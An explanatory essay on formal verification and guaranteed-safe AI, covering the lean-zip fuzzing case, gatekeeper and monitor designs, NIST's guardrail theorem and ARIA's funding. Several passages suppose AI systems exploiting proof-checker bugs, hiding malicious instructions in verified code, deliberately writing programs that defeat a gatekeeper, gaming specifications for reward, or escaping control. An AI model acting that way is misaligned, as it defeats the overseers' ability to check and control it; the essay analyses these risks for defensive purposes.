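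*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt in April 2026 to break the library. The experimenter deleted the theorems and documentation to keep the Claude agent doing the testing from learning that the code was verified and giving up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours to test compression, decompression and the reading of archive files. It also wrote 48 files that imitated known attacks on zlib, a much older library for the same compression formats.

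After 105.8 million runs, Claude had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. Without knowing about the proofs, it described the code as among the most memory-safe it had analysed. By the rule of three, this many clean random runs would put the chance of a memory error at no more than about 1 in 35 million per run. But a fuzzer's inputs aren't a random sample of the ones attackers would choose, so this limit is a poor guide to the risk from an attack.

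Claude did find two bugs elsewhere. A 156-byte ZIP file that listed its contents as several exabytes could crash lean-zip, because the program tried to reserve that much memory. The other bug was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

A program with a valid proof can therefore still fail for three reasons, each with a different remedy. Nobody may have stated the property that mattered, the proof may not cover the part that failed, or one of its assumptions may be false.

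### The property that nobody stated

A compression library that returned an empty file for every input would never crash, so it could pass Anthropic's test. The main lean-zip theorem rules out such a library because it requires decompression to restore the original data. But a program that copied its input unchanged when compressing and decompressing would also satisfy the theorem. Morrison's project therefore also includes proofs about the steps of the compression format.

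A logic bug is a violation of the unwritten rules for how software should behave. According to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), these bugs rarely cause the kinds of failure that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes two of the four. In one, the model reads the code for flaws. In another, it attempts an informal proof that the program is correct, and there may be a bug wherever the proof fails. Attempting an informal proof can work without a complete formal specification, but finding no bugs this way doesn't guarantee that the program is correct.

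The same distinction applies when AI writes the formal specification. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude formalise the company's software kit for building agents, using a couple of short prompts. This led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome the result but point out that it doesn't establish whether the code is correct, because a proof applies only to its own model and specification.

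Some software already has a written standard to check it against. For example, Claude proved that the compression code in the Linux kernel follows RFC 1950, the public specification of the zlib format. Anyone who needs a zlib-compatible program has good reason to accept that document as the definition of correct behavior.

Programming languages are harder because programmers often rely on what the existing software does. In another part of the October study, Claude wrote an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) for a subset of Python and proved that it matches a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. The team then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. OpenNET reports that the results matched in 99.95% of cases and that the differences were known edge cases. At that rate, roughly 850 programs gave different results.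 It makes sense to use both proof and tests, because the proof covers every program in the subset but depends on the description, whereas the tests compare the interpreter with CPython itself but cover only a sample.

Sometimes nobody can write a satisfactory definition of what software should do. Anthropic faced this problem when it rewrote the service through which customers' programs reach Claude, switching from Python to Rust to use less computing power per request, because customers depended on quirks that no test covered. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week, but gaining confidence in it was harder. *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes how engineers checked the new service against the old one while teams of Claude agents tracked down differences. This method needs no written definition, but a perfect copy would also have the old service's mistakes.

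### The part that the proof didn't cover

The ZIP file that crashed lean-zip exploited its archive parser, the part that reads the list of files in an archive. Morrison's proofs cover compression and decompression, but no theorem covered the parser. The parser read the claimed size from the file and requested that much memory without checking whether the file was large enough to hold the data. The ordinary unzip program makes this check.

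A 2011 test of C compilers found the same pattern. Researchers generated random C programs to look for bugs in several compilers, including CompCert, which was partly verified. They found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation steps but did find some in its unverified front end, the part that first processes the C code.

In Anthropic's study, the proofs cover only the code that an entry point can reach. If a library has 50 functions and its entry points use 20 of them, the other 30 may still crash. The proofs also don't cover inputs of 64 MB or more, or bugs that occur only when several threads run at once.

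A customer who sees only the words "formally verified" may not be able to tell which parts of the software the proofs cover. Symbolic Software (2026) reported six vulnerabilities in cryptographic software from a developer known for formal verification. Two of the most serious were in hpke-rs, an encryption library that some of Signal's code depends on. One could make the library reuse a number that must be different for every message, which can make encryption insecure. The developer responded by describing the strengths and limits of formal verification, and said it would be very interested in bugs that verification should have caught. Symbolic Software then described what it considered to be bugs in the verified code itself.

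Keles (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Keles is optimistic about the technology but isn't much more confident in a system after hearing that it is "formally verified," because people use the phrase to mean many different things.

One remedy is to prove more of the software correct, which is becoming practical. The HACMS engineers used another, which was to verify the boundary around the unverified parts. If the archive parser ran in its own compartment with a memory limit, a malicious ZIP file could still crash the parser but not the rest of the program.

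### The trusted base that was wrong

The memory error in Lean's runtime is more worrying, because every proof about a compiled Lean program assumes that the runtime works. When a program asks for space for n bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records and reserves n + 24. On a 64-bit computer, a number can't exceed 2^64 − 1, and anything larger starts again from zero. If n is 2^64 − 1, the sum is

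(2^64 − 1) + 24 = 2^64 + 23,

which the computer stores as 23. The runtime therefore reserves about 23 bytes, and the program then reads in data as if it had almost unlimited space.

The malicious ZIP file could trigger this bug only because the unverified parser passed on the claimed size. If someone had proved that the parser never requests more bytes than the file contains, this ZIP file would have been harmless. But the bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and other programs could still have triggered it.

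The tools that check code and proofs can also have bugs. The bug behind Trail of Bits' joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. In December 2026, Anthropic described how Claude had tried to prove a central guarantee of the Rust language, that code written in its "safe" subset can't access invalid memory, and had instead found dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that reads memory after the computer has released it, because of a bug that had been in the Rust compiler for more than seven years. A proof about Rust source code, such as the one for the Python interpreter, has to rely on the compiler, unlike a proof about the compiled instructions.

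According to Faisal, Claude also found more than 100 flaws in Linux's eBPF verifier, a gatekeeper that many computers already use. It examines small programs that users want to run inside the kernel and is supposed to let them run only if they are safe. A flaw in such a checker can make it reject harmless programs or accept dangerous ones.

Moving the proof down to the processor's instructions makes the trusted base smaller but doesn't eliminate it. According to Leip, the x86 proof assumes that the processor matches the one in the developers' test machine, that the operating system doesn't refuse certain requests for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The theorem also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, though it restricts what the program can do before crashing. Someone who needs the program to start reliably, for example to run the tank's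 pump, would need a stronger theorem.

The model of the processor can also be wrong. Engineers can check it by running the same instructions in the model and on a real chip and comparing the results. This may miss rare differences, but thousands of proofs can use the same processor model, so each corrected error improves all later work. The tank's owner lacks this advantage, because a better estimate of p for one tank does little to help estimate it for the next.

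### What the proofs mean for the safety of an AI system

Engineers could in principle prove that the software running a language model never crashes, but the proof would reveal almost nothing about how the model behaves. The software reads the model's weights, or parameters, from a file and uses them to calculate the next word. A theorem that holds for every possible weights file holds for both a helpful model and a dangerous one. To distinguish them, the theorem would have to be about particular weights and a property such as "never gives harmful advice", which nobody can state precisely.

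On the scales that Dalrymple and colleagues use, the October proofs have a verifier at level 10, the highest, but a specification at about level 3, for limited properties. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't raise the specification's level.

The proofs are more useful for protecting other systems from AI, the strategy Omohundro defended against Dickson's objection. If a server's software is proven to have no memory errors, an AI agent can't break in by exploiting them, which is a common method of attack. The agent could still steal a password or trick an employee into letting it in.

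Verified software can also help contain an AI system. A kernel like seL4 can keep an agent's programs from reading other programs' memory or using the network except through a gatekeeper. Here too, the proof covers only the barrier, not the effects of what the gatekeeper lets through.

When an AI writes code, a proof can replace much of the human review, but only for the properties someone specified. Suppose an AI writes a new program for the tank's controller and proves that it never crashes. The program could still contain a hidden instruction to leave the inlet valve open on a certain date. A theorem that the program always sets the valve and pump according to the approved pumping rule would exclude this. The owner can read such a theorem because the pumping rule is short. For a program with thousands of functions, the complete specification might be nearly as long as the code and just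 as easy to get wrong.

An untrustworthy AI also makes errors in the trusted base more dangerous. A human programmer who wants a correct program has no reason to exploit a bug in Lean, but an AI that has learned to get its proofs accepted might, especially when the theorem it needs is false. Claude found the runtime error in a weekend without looking for flaws in Lean. A second, independently written checker reduces this risk, as it did for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But it can't help if both checkers rely on the same faulty model of the processor, so the 26,000 trusted lines in a project like AlphaProof Code deserve more scrutiny than the 6.5 million lines of proof.

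## Checking outputs while the system runs

An assurance that the owner gets before installing a system holds only while the world model stays accurate. Suppose the tank's owner installs the AI's pumping rule with a valid proof for p = 0.25, and two years later limescale in the pump raises p to 0.30. The proof is still correct for p = 0.25, but the tank now breaks the owner's limit.

A gatekeeper can check each action against the world model before it takes effect, and a run-time monitor can check the world model against what happens. The owner needs both, because a gatekeeper with an outdated model will keep approving dangerous actions.

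### The gatekeeper cycle

In ARIA's original 2024 thesis, Dalrymple described a gatekeeper that works alongside a backup controller. Before each action, the verifier must certify that the backup controller would very likely still be able to bring the system to a safe state afterwards. The backup controller has to be safe but doesn't have to do anything useful. Dalrymple took the design from *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021).

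Suppose the AI now controls the tank's inlet valve directly and makes a new decision every minute. Opening the valve wide can raise the water by three levels in a minute. The fallback is to close the valve and start an emergency pump. The pump takes a minute to start, during which the water can rise by one more level, and then it lowers the water by one level a minute. The fallback therefore prevents an overflow if it begins when the water is at level 8 or below.

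One cycle goes like this:

1. The sensor reports that the water is at level 5.
2. The AI proposes opening the valve wide for the next minute.
3. The verifier calculates the worst result, which is level 8. It then checks the fallback from there and finds that the water would reach level 9 at most.
4. The verifier accepts, so the valve opens. The gatekeeper keeps the fallback ready for the following minute.

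A minute later the water is at level 7, and the AI again proposes opening the valve wide. The water could reach level 10, so the verifier rejects the proposal. The gatekeeper carries out the fallback, which the verifier checked in the previous cycle, and the water rises no higher than level 8 before it falls. The gatekeeper also uses the fallback if the verifier hasn't finished when the minute is up. The AI gets control back as soon as the verifier accepts one of its proposals in time.

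The verifier has to check more than the next minute. From level 6, opening the valve wide could raise the water to level 9 at most in that minute, which isn't an overflow. But the fallback would then start at level 9, and the water could reach the top before the pump started.

The safety proof shows that the gatekeeper always has a safe plan, whatever the AI proposes. The gatekeeper starts with a safe fallback plan, and in each cycle it either replaces its current plan with one the verifier has checked or carries out the next step of the current plan. In the version by Mehmood and colleagues, even the program that writes the fallback plans can be unreliable, because the verifier checks every plan. They tested this with neural networks that steered 15 simulated F-16 aircraft across a circle. Two aircraft collided when the networks had direct control, but with the gatekeeper all 15 stayed at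 least 1,500 feet apart.

A gatekeeper that rejected everything would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues proved a second theorem about when the AI keeps control. Every command the AI proposes must leave a safe fallback available, the planner must find that fallback, and the verifier must accept it. A slow verifier therefore reduces the system's usefulness but not its safety.

The proof is weaker if the fallback is only "very likely" to work, as in Dalrymple's version. Suppose each approved action has a 1 in a million chance of leaving the water in a state the fallback can't handle. If the system acts once a minute, it takes 525,600 actions a year, so the proof guarantees only about a 47% chance of avoiding such a state for a whole year.

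### How long a monitor takes to notice a change

None of this helps if the model of the pump is wrong, so Dalrymple wanted software to monitor whether incoming data fit the world model, especially the safety proof's assumptions. Ammann kept this in the 2026 thesis as an extra layer of protection, although ARIA no longer expects timely international agreement on gatekeepers.

The tank's monitor can detect a rise in p from 0.25 to 0.30 by keeping a score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score by 0.30/0.25 = 1.2 whenever the water rises, and by 0.70/0.75, or about 0.93, whenever the water falls. If the two values of p were equally likely at the start, the score gives the odds in favour of 0.30. The alarm sounds when the odds reach 100 to 1.

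If p really is 0.30, the natural logarithm of the score grows on average by

0.30 × ln(1.2) + 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.75) = 0.0064

per step. The logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the alarm takes about 4.6/0.0064, or 720 steps on average.

At p = 0.30 an episode lasts about five steps, so 720 steps contain about 145 episodes. The chance of at least one overflow in that time is about 12%. If a flood costs £2 million, the expected loss before the alarm is about £270,000.

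The owner could set the alarm to sound earlier, but this makes false alarms more likely. If p is still 0.25, the score stays the same on average, so by the same argument as for Bengio's imaginary stock, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100.

| Alarm sounds at odds of | Average steps to the alarm if p = 0.30 | Chance of an overflow first | Chance of ever giving a false alarm if p = 0.25 |
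|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 360 | 6% | At most 10% |
| 100 to 1 | 720 | 12% | At most 1% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 1,080 | 18% | At most 0.1% |

These figures assume that the monitor starts when the fault does. If the tank first runs normally for 7,200 steps, the score falls so low that the alarm takes about 7,600 steps to go off after p changes. The usual remedy is to stop the score from falling below 1. With the alarm set at 100, the average delay is then a little under 600 steps, but a healthy tank also gives a false alarm roughly every 17,000 steps. With the alarm set at 10, the delay is about 240 steps and a false alarm comes roughly every 1,300. Each false alarm puts the tank on its fallback until someone inspects it, and the owner loses the rule's savings in the meantime.

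Small faults are hard to detect. At p = 0.27 the tank overflows in 3 of 10,000 episodes, which exceeds the limit, but the score for 0.30 against 0.25 tends to fall, so the monitor may miss the fault. A monitor that compares 0.27 with 0.25 would detect it after about 4,400 steps. Larger faults take less time to detect but do damage sooner. If p jumps to 0.5, the original monitor detects the change in about 80 steps, or five episodes, but the owner should expect about one overflow in that time.

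Monitoring works even less well for faults that affect only rare situations. Suppose the inlet valve sticks only when the tank is nearly full. A separate monitor for levels 7 to 9 would need only about 32 steps at those levels to reach odds of 100 to 1. But the water gets that high so rarely that this would take about 2,200 episodes, and the tank would overflow two or three times first. The owner would do better to test the valve directly.

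### When an alarm or a fallback doesn't help

Some effects appear long after the decision. Suppose an AI chooses a cheap sealant for water tanks, and the sealant starts to leak after two years. If a builder uses it on one tank a day, about 730 tanks will contain it before the monitor can detect the first leak.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or goes into a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. A shorter period also makes verification easier, because the proof has to cover fewer steps. But the time limit helps with the sealant only if the builder also limits how many tanks get it before the first results are in.

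Shutting down can itself be dangerous. A self-driving car's controller can't safely be switched off at full speed, so the fallback has to steer the car to the side of the road and stop it. A drone can land, but fast aircraft can't stop, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest having them fly in separate circles until a person intervenes. Their theorem requires the fallback to stay safe forever, which circling does only in a model that leaves out fuel.

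The fallback may also depend on the assumption that has just failed. If a power cut stops the tank's main pump, it will probably stop the emergency pump too. An overflow pipe avoids this problem because it needs no electricity. For the same reason, Dalrymple and colleagues would give a self-driving car's backup system a world model with weaker assumptions.

Advice is harder to safeguard because nobody can take it back. A gatekeeper can hold a chatbot's answer before the customer sees it, but no controller can take over once the customer has read the wrong dose. The monitor may also have no record of what happened, since few customers report back. Almost all the protection has to come from the check beforehand, which lacks an adequate specification and a model of the user.

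### Guarantees for the layers of an AI agent

An agent built on a language model may interpret an instruction, plan a route and move a robot's arm, and no single check covers all of these. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a separate check for each stage at which new information becomes available.

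Their example is a care robot that has to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water to anyone who needs it and not disturb people who are resting. The "user layer" compares the plan with the instruction and the home's rules before the robot looks at its surroundings. It would reject a plan to enter a room during rest hours. The "operational layer" checks whether engineers certified the robot for the current conditions, and blocks the visit to Room 15 because of a clinical procedure there. The "functional layer" controls the robot's movements, limiting the force of the arm and stopping the robot if a resident steps into the corridor.

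Each layer has a contract under which its guarantee holds with a stated probability if its assumption holds. One layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) had already combined fallback controllers with contracts between components. Bensalem and colleagues extend this approach to agents whose language models behave unpredictably.

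If each layer keeps its guarantee 99% of the time, all three do so at least 97% of the time. Each layer covers a different danger, so one layer can't make up for another's failure. For example, even a very reliable arm can't correct a plan that sends the robot to the wrong room.

Engineers can get a better figure by measuring how often each layer works when the earlier ones have worked, then multiplying the rates. If the rates are 99%, 99.5% and 99.8%, the robot is safe 98.3% of the time. This method doesn't require the layers to fail independently.

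Another proposed formula starts with the 97% minimum, adds the chance, for each pair of layers, that both fail, and wrongly treats the result as a lower bound on the chance that the robot is safe. Suppose the same language model runs all three layers, and a fault makes them all fail together 1% of the time. The formula gives 97% + 3% = 100%, but the robot is safe only 99% of the time. Subtracting the chance that all three fail together corrects the error.

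Measuring the probabilities is the main practical problem. To meet a limit as strict as the tank's 1 in 5,000, each layer could fail at most once in 15,000 runs. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 45,000 clean, independent runs per layer, and engineers have to start again whenever the developer updates the language model. The steps within a run aren't independent, since each depends on earlier ones. Some statistical methods allow for this dependence, including scores like the tank monitor's, but Bensalem and colleagues know of none that anyone has adapted to such layers.

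They also leave out teams of agents, where one agent may mislead another without giving any obviously malicious instruction. Running three checks in a row takes time, so the proposal suits only agents that plan more slowly than the checks run. The proposal is still a design, and its numbers are illustrative.

### NIST's theorem about guardrails

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, which is an input written to make an AI system break its rules. Vassilev (2026) published the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. It adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that a consistent, finite set of rules for mathematics always leaves some true statements unprovable.

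Vassilev assumes an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A checker accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. The argument has four steps.

1. The system's policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. Pick a large number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many shorter programs, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
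3. Suppose the checker could confirm this statement for some blocked prompt. A search program could then go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
4. The search program needs a fixed number of bits plus about log₂ n bits to store n. For large n, that is fewer than n bits in total. So a short program outputs x after all, which contradicts what the checker confirmed.

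The checker therefore can't confirm the statement for any blocked prompt, although it is true for infinitely many of them. Gregory Chaitin published essentially the same argument in 1974.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy doesn't follow from the theorem. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether the system lets it through. Every prompt in the proof is one that the policy already blocks. The theorem would still apply to a guardrail that blocked every prompt and so let nothing harmful through.

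The version of the theorem for real systems, which accept only prompts up to a certain length, has another problem. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false for every blocked prompt. Vassilev counts the checker's failure to confirm this statement as support for the theorem, but no checker should confirm a false statement. Because the number of prompts is finite, a table listing the right decision for each would be a perfect guardrail. Such a table is logically possible, though too large for anyone to build.

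NIST's practical advice is still good. Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new adversarial prompts, updating the guardrails to block them, and preparing to limit the damage when one gets through. The best reason to do this is that, in practice, attackers keep finding wordings that filters misclassify. The advice applies to any gatekeeper that relies on a language model to interpret its rules.

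The theorem doesn't rule out guarantees in general or show that every fixed set of safeguards must fail. An attacker's prompt might get the AI to propose flooding the server room, but a sound verifier would reject the proposal however the prompt was worded.

### What no gatekeeper can do

Other theorems do limit gatekeepers. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) covers programs that must never perform a forbidden action, such as opening a safe. Someone who watches a program run will see any violation when it happens. But no set of rules whose evidence a machine can check will approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one.

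One example is a program that looks for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or disproved. Running it for a million steps reveals no problem.

A time limit makes the question answerable, but not always quickly. A program can contain a copy of the gatekeeper's checker, run it on the program's own code, and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to do this, its prediction will be wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore sometimes take about as long as the program's time limit. In the gatekeeper cycle, such a program would cause a timeout and the fallback would take over.

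Such cases are rare among ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, and 1.6% of those that the methods could classify were unsafe. Running each program for 128 steps was enough to catch every unsafe one. But an AI trying to get past the gatekeeper could write the difficult kind on purpose.

A gatekeeper can avoid the problem by approving only programs that it can prove safe and rejecting the rest. Linux's eBPF verifier is designed to work this way. The theorem implies that such a gatekeeper will always reject some safe programs, which makes it less useful but no less safe.

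*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that nobody can verify a general AI system, even with the help of a more capable AI supervisor, and that less exact, bounded checks can be evaded. This is a serious objection to certifying everything such a system might ever do. The tank's gatekeeper has a much easier task, because it has to check only the next minute and a fallback, and can reject any proposal it can't prove safe.

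## Research programmes and who pays for them

An engineer could build the tank's gatekeeper in a few weeks. A gatekeeper for an electricity grid would need a much larger world model, a language for writing the specification, and tools for finding and checking proofs. Few companies will pay for all that before someone shows that it works. The main dedicated funding comes from a British government agency and from philanthropists. The agency now spends its money mostly on formal proof, while the philanthropists support Bengio's work on estimating risk.

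### ARIA's original plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds speculative research for the British government. It committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple as the first director. ARIA's launch statement, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), announced a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits on a particular task, such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials. In April 2025, ARIA was still promising guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

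Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each of which had to answer a common objection:

| Objection | Planned answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A tool with which experts on power grids or epidemics can write models and specifications | ARIA expanded this work |
| An AI system that provably meets a specification can't compete economically | A controller with proven safety bounds that outperforms uncertified ones in a simulation | ARIA cancelled this work in November 2025 |
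| Nobody would use such a system | An organisation that runs one in its everyday operations | ARIA redirected this work to cybersecurity in 2026 |

Dalrymple also hoped the plan would lead governments and companies to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees, until those systems could protect people from any AI that escaped control. Such an agreement lasts only if nobody gains by leaving it, and a long wait with little income would tempt someone to leave. The 2024 thesis therefore aimed for a wait of less than 15 years, during which the guaranteed systems would earn more than 5% of what unrestricted AI could earn. Both numbers come from a simplified game-theoretic model, so they are at best a rough guide to how governments would behave.

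### The cancelled machine-learning phase

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit to develop the machine-learning side of the gatekeeper. It paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple realised that ARIA would probably choose none of them. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls telling colleagues this, and one asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" ARIA's chief executive agreed to stop on a call soon afterwards.

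The reason was that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple had expected. AI companies seemed likely to develop many of the necessary abilities anyway, so a specialised team would add little.

This forecast was right about finding proofs. Less than a year later, Anthropic used Claude, a general-purpose model, to write the proofs about 123 software libraries. But the cancelled phase would also have trained neural networks to be easier to verify. Most neural certificates still cover systems with only a few variables, and AI companies have less commercial reason to do this part of the work, so it may not get done now.

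### A new director and a new thesis

In early 2026, Dalrymple became the programme's technical advisor and Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, took over as director. ARIA listed Ammann as director in mid-October 2026, but by 2 December it listed a programme team with no director and gave no explanation.

Ammann gave two reasons for changing course in a new thesis published in May 2026. AI was progressing fast, which had led ARIA to move the £18 million into tools, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore try to make society more resilient to AI, which doesn't require every AI developer to cooperate. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

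The tools are for teams of AI agents that write models and proofs together. One is a database that can refuse a change without a proof. If an agent revised the tank's pumping rule, for example, the database would accept the new version only with a proof that it still met the owner's limit. If two agents made conflicting changes, the database would show which requirement the combination broke, whereas ordinary version-control software shows only which lines differ.

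The database needs a common language for describing very different systems, from computer programs to chemical plants. ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the first year of this theoretical work and expected to make 10 to 16 awards, but its list from June 2026 has 22 projects. They are supposed to produce a single definition of the language, about as long as a dissertation. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) advertised £14.2 million for three to six teams to work on the software.

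### From power grids to cybersecurity

The third technical area began as planned. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine British teams received grants, two of them for projects led from Oxford. The teams were to study what users needed and prepare tests. According to the notice on the government's Find a Tender service, two to four groups would then get much more money to apply the tools in their own fields.

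ARIA cancelled that second round in early 2026, although the nine teams could finish their existing projects. The plan had assumed that companies might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available. If so, a gatekeeper could have offered a safer way to release such systems than an ordinary chatbot. ARIA concluded that events had disproved the assumption.

The replacement, a call for cybersecurity proposals in May 2026, offered £20 million for software components with machine-checked proofs of their most important security properties. ARIA has since chosen eight projects, which share £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA is still accepting applications.

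Teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component, and then an independent red team spends a week attacking it. In the last week, they study the results and choose the next target. ARIA pays for the attacks because a proof can't be relied on if its specification or assumptions are wrong.

A project running from September 2026 to the end of November 2027 has time for eight cycles. ARIA expects teams of only two to four people to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, or up to £1.6 million in total. That is roughly half of the £2.5 million to £3.5 million the call offered each team. When seL4 was verified, nearly all the money for such a proof would have gone on salaries.

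Dalrymple's preferred first target was a verified firewall for the connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These connections increasingly use the internet instead of dedicated wires. The May call also suggested verifying the software that runs AI models, as well as proof checkers. A bug in a widely used checker could undermine thousands of proofs, so verifying one may be especially worthwhile.

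### What five of the theory and application projects are doing

Mirco Giacobbe's project at the University of Birmingham extends supermartingale certificates to rules about the order of events. The tank's certificate proves a limit on the chance of an overflow, but an owner might also want a proof that "whenever the alarm sounds, the pump eventually starts". Giacobbe co-wrote the 2024 work that used small neural networks to certify computer chips.

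Alessandro Abate's project at Oxford, SAINT, aims to certify AI agents that act in the world. He also co-wrote the 2026 work on using value functions as certificates.

David Jaz Myers at Topos Research UK and the independent researcher Matteo Capucci lead separate projects on describing large systems in terms of their parts. In April 2026 they published *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, on when proofs that the parts of a system settle combine into a proof for the whole. Suppose one tank drains into another. An engineer might prove that the second tank's level settles if its inflow does, and that the first tank's outflow settles. Together, these prove that both tanks settle. If the second tank also pumped water back into the first, each proof would depend on the other, and the engineer would need a further argument to show that the reasoning isn't circular.

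SAILS, a project led by the start-up HASH, is about supply chains for medicines. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models and looked for the most promising uses of AI. The team is now working with industrial partners. Most of this is world-model and specification work, which must come before any proof that an AI's delivery plan is safe.

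These projects have produced useful theorems and models, but no gatekeeper that protects a working supply chain or power grid. ARIA's *Funded projects* marked at least seven of the 22 theory projects as closed by September 2026.

### Whether the programme still serves AI safety

One criticism is that ARIA set out to check what AI systems do but now mainly pays to fix software. Protecting a phone from hackers is worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether an AI's plan for a power grid is safe.

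ARIA mainly argues that secure software limits the damage AI can do. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann argues that AI tools for finding bugs help attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders also need time to install each fix. A proof can remove a whole class of bugs at once. ARIA also says that results come sooner in information technology than in industries such as energy, which matters if AI is advancing quickly.

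Verified software is worth funding because it also protects against AI systems that have no gatekeeper. A gatekeeper works only if the AI's operator installs it, but a server without exploitable bugs resists attacks from any AI, including one run by a criminal.

The benefit is smaller than ARIA's largest estimate, however. In its May 2026 call, ARIA estimates that secure software could be worth at least £1 trillion a year worldwide. That estimate is based on a total cost of cyberattacks that comes partly from assuming a 2020 figure doubled in five years. ARIA also estimates that only 30–40% of the cost comes from attacks that don't rely on phishing, other trickery or compromised suppliers, and proofs about code would do little against the rest.

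ARIA also hopes that AI companies will train their models on its open-source tools. A model that has to prove its code correct for every input can't earn a reward just by passing a few tests. But it can still exploit a mistake in the specification, and the training would make it more capable as well as more reliable. Dalrymple calls the arrangement a "win-win", which is true only if verification improves faster than the models' ability to cause harm.

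Finally, Ammann expects the same methods to move on to robots, medical devices and energy systems. This is the weakest part of the answer, because in May ARIA hadn't decided whether to hold another call for applications in 2027, the year the programme ends. The criticism is therefore mostly right about the original idea. ARIA still supports AI safety by making other systems harder to attack, but it has given up the large demonstrations that would have tested whether a gatekeeper can limit an AI's effects on the physical world.

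### LawZero's donors

LawZero began in June 2025 with about $30 million. Its donors included Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. Max Tegmark, who co-wrote "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", is president of the Future of Life Institute. NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026.

LawZero's donors are paying for an honest predictor that can estimate whether another AI's action would cause harm. They have received a detailed design and a mathematical safety argument, but no published test of the complete system. This is a riskier investment than ARIA's cybersecurity projects, because LawZero's safety argument depends on training a new kind of model from scratch, while a verified firewall is useful even if no larger system ever includes it. If the training succeeds, the predictor could help with chatbots and other AI systems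 for which nobody can write a formal specification.

### Other public money and companies that sell proofs

The US agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation have proposed a joint programme called AI Forge and asked universities to submit ideas by 22 June 2026. The grant-advice company Granted describes projects of $750,000 to $3 million on interpretability (working out what happens inside an AI model), control, and adversarial robustness (withstanding inputs designed to make a model fail). Such research could strengthen a gatekeeper, but it doesn't require a world model or a proof. DARPA's larger contribution to guaranteed safe AI is still its older work on verified helicopter software. The official who led that work, Kathleen Fisher, is now ARIA's chief executive.

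Companies have a more immediate reason to pay for proofs, since their customers need to trust AI-written code. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes three such companies. Harmonic says that its AI agent Aristotle fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic with very large numbers and proved that a faster version gives the same results as the original. SF-Tensor says it is translating NVIDIA's PTX, a low-level language for graphics chips, into Lean so that it can prove programs for those chips correct. &Truth has announced plans to prove AI-generated software correct, also in Lean.

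These are the companies' own claims, and the last is only a plan, but Harmonic's example shows what customers are likely to buy. The original library serves as a specification for the faster one, so nobody has to define from scratch what the code should do. "Harmless advice" has no such original, and a company that sells proofs has little reason to spend years looking for a definition.

Anthropic's work with the verification company Theorem also concerns software that customers already use. AI companies may therefore fund much of the progress in finding proofs, while public and philanthropic funders have to pay for specifications of harm and models of the world.

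### Estimation and proof compared

| Funding | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA, theory | Up to £3.5 million in the first year | Languages for models, specifications and certificates |
| ARIA, platform | £14.2 million | Tools for writing models and checking proofs |
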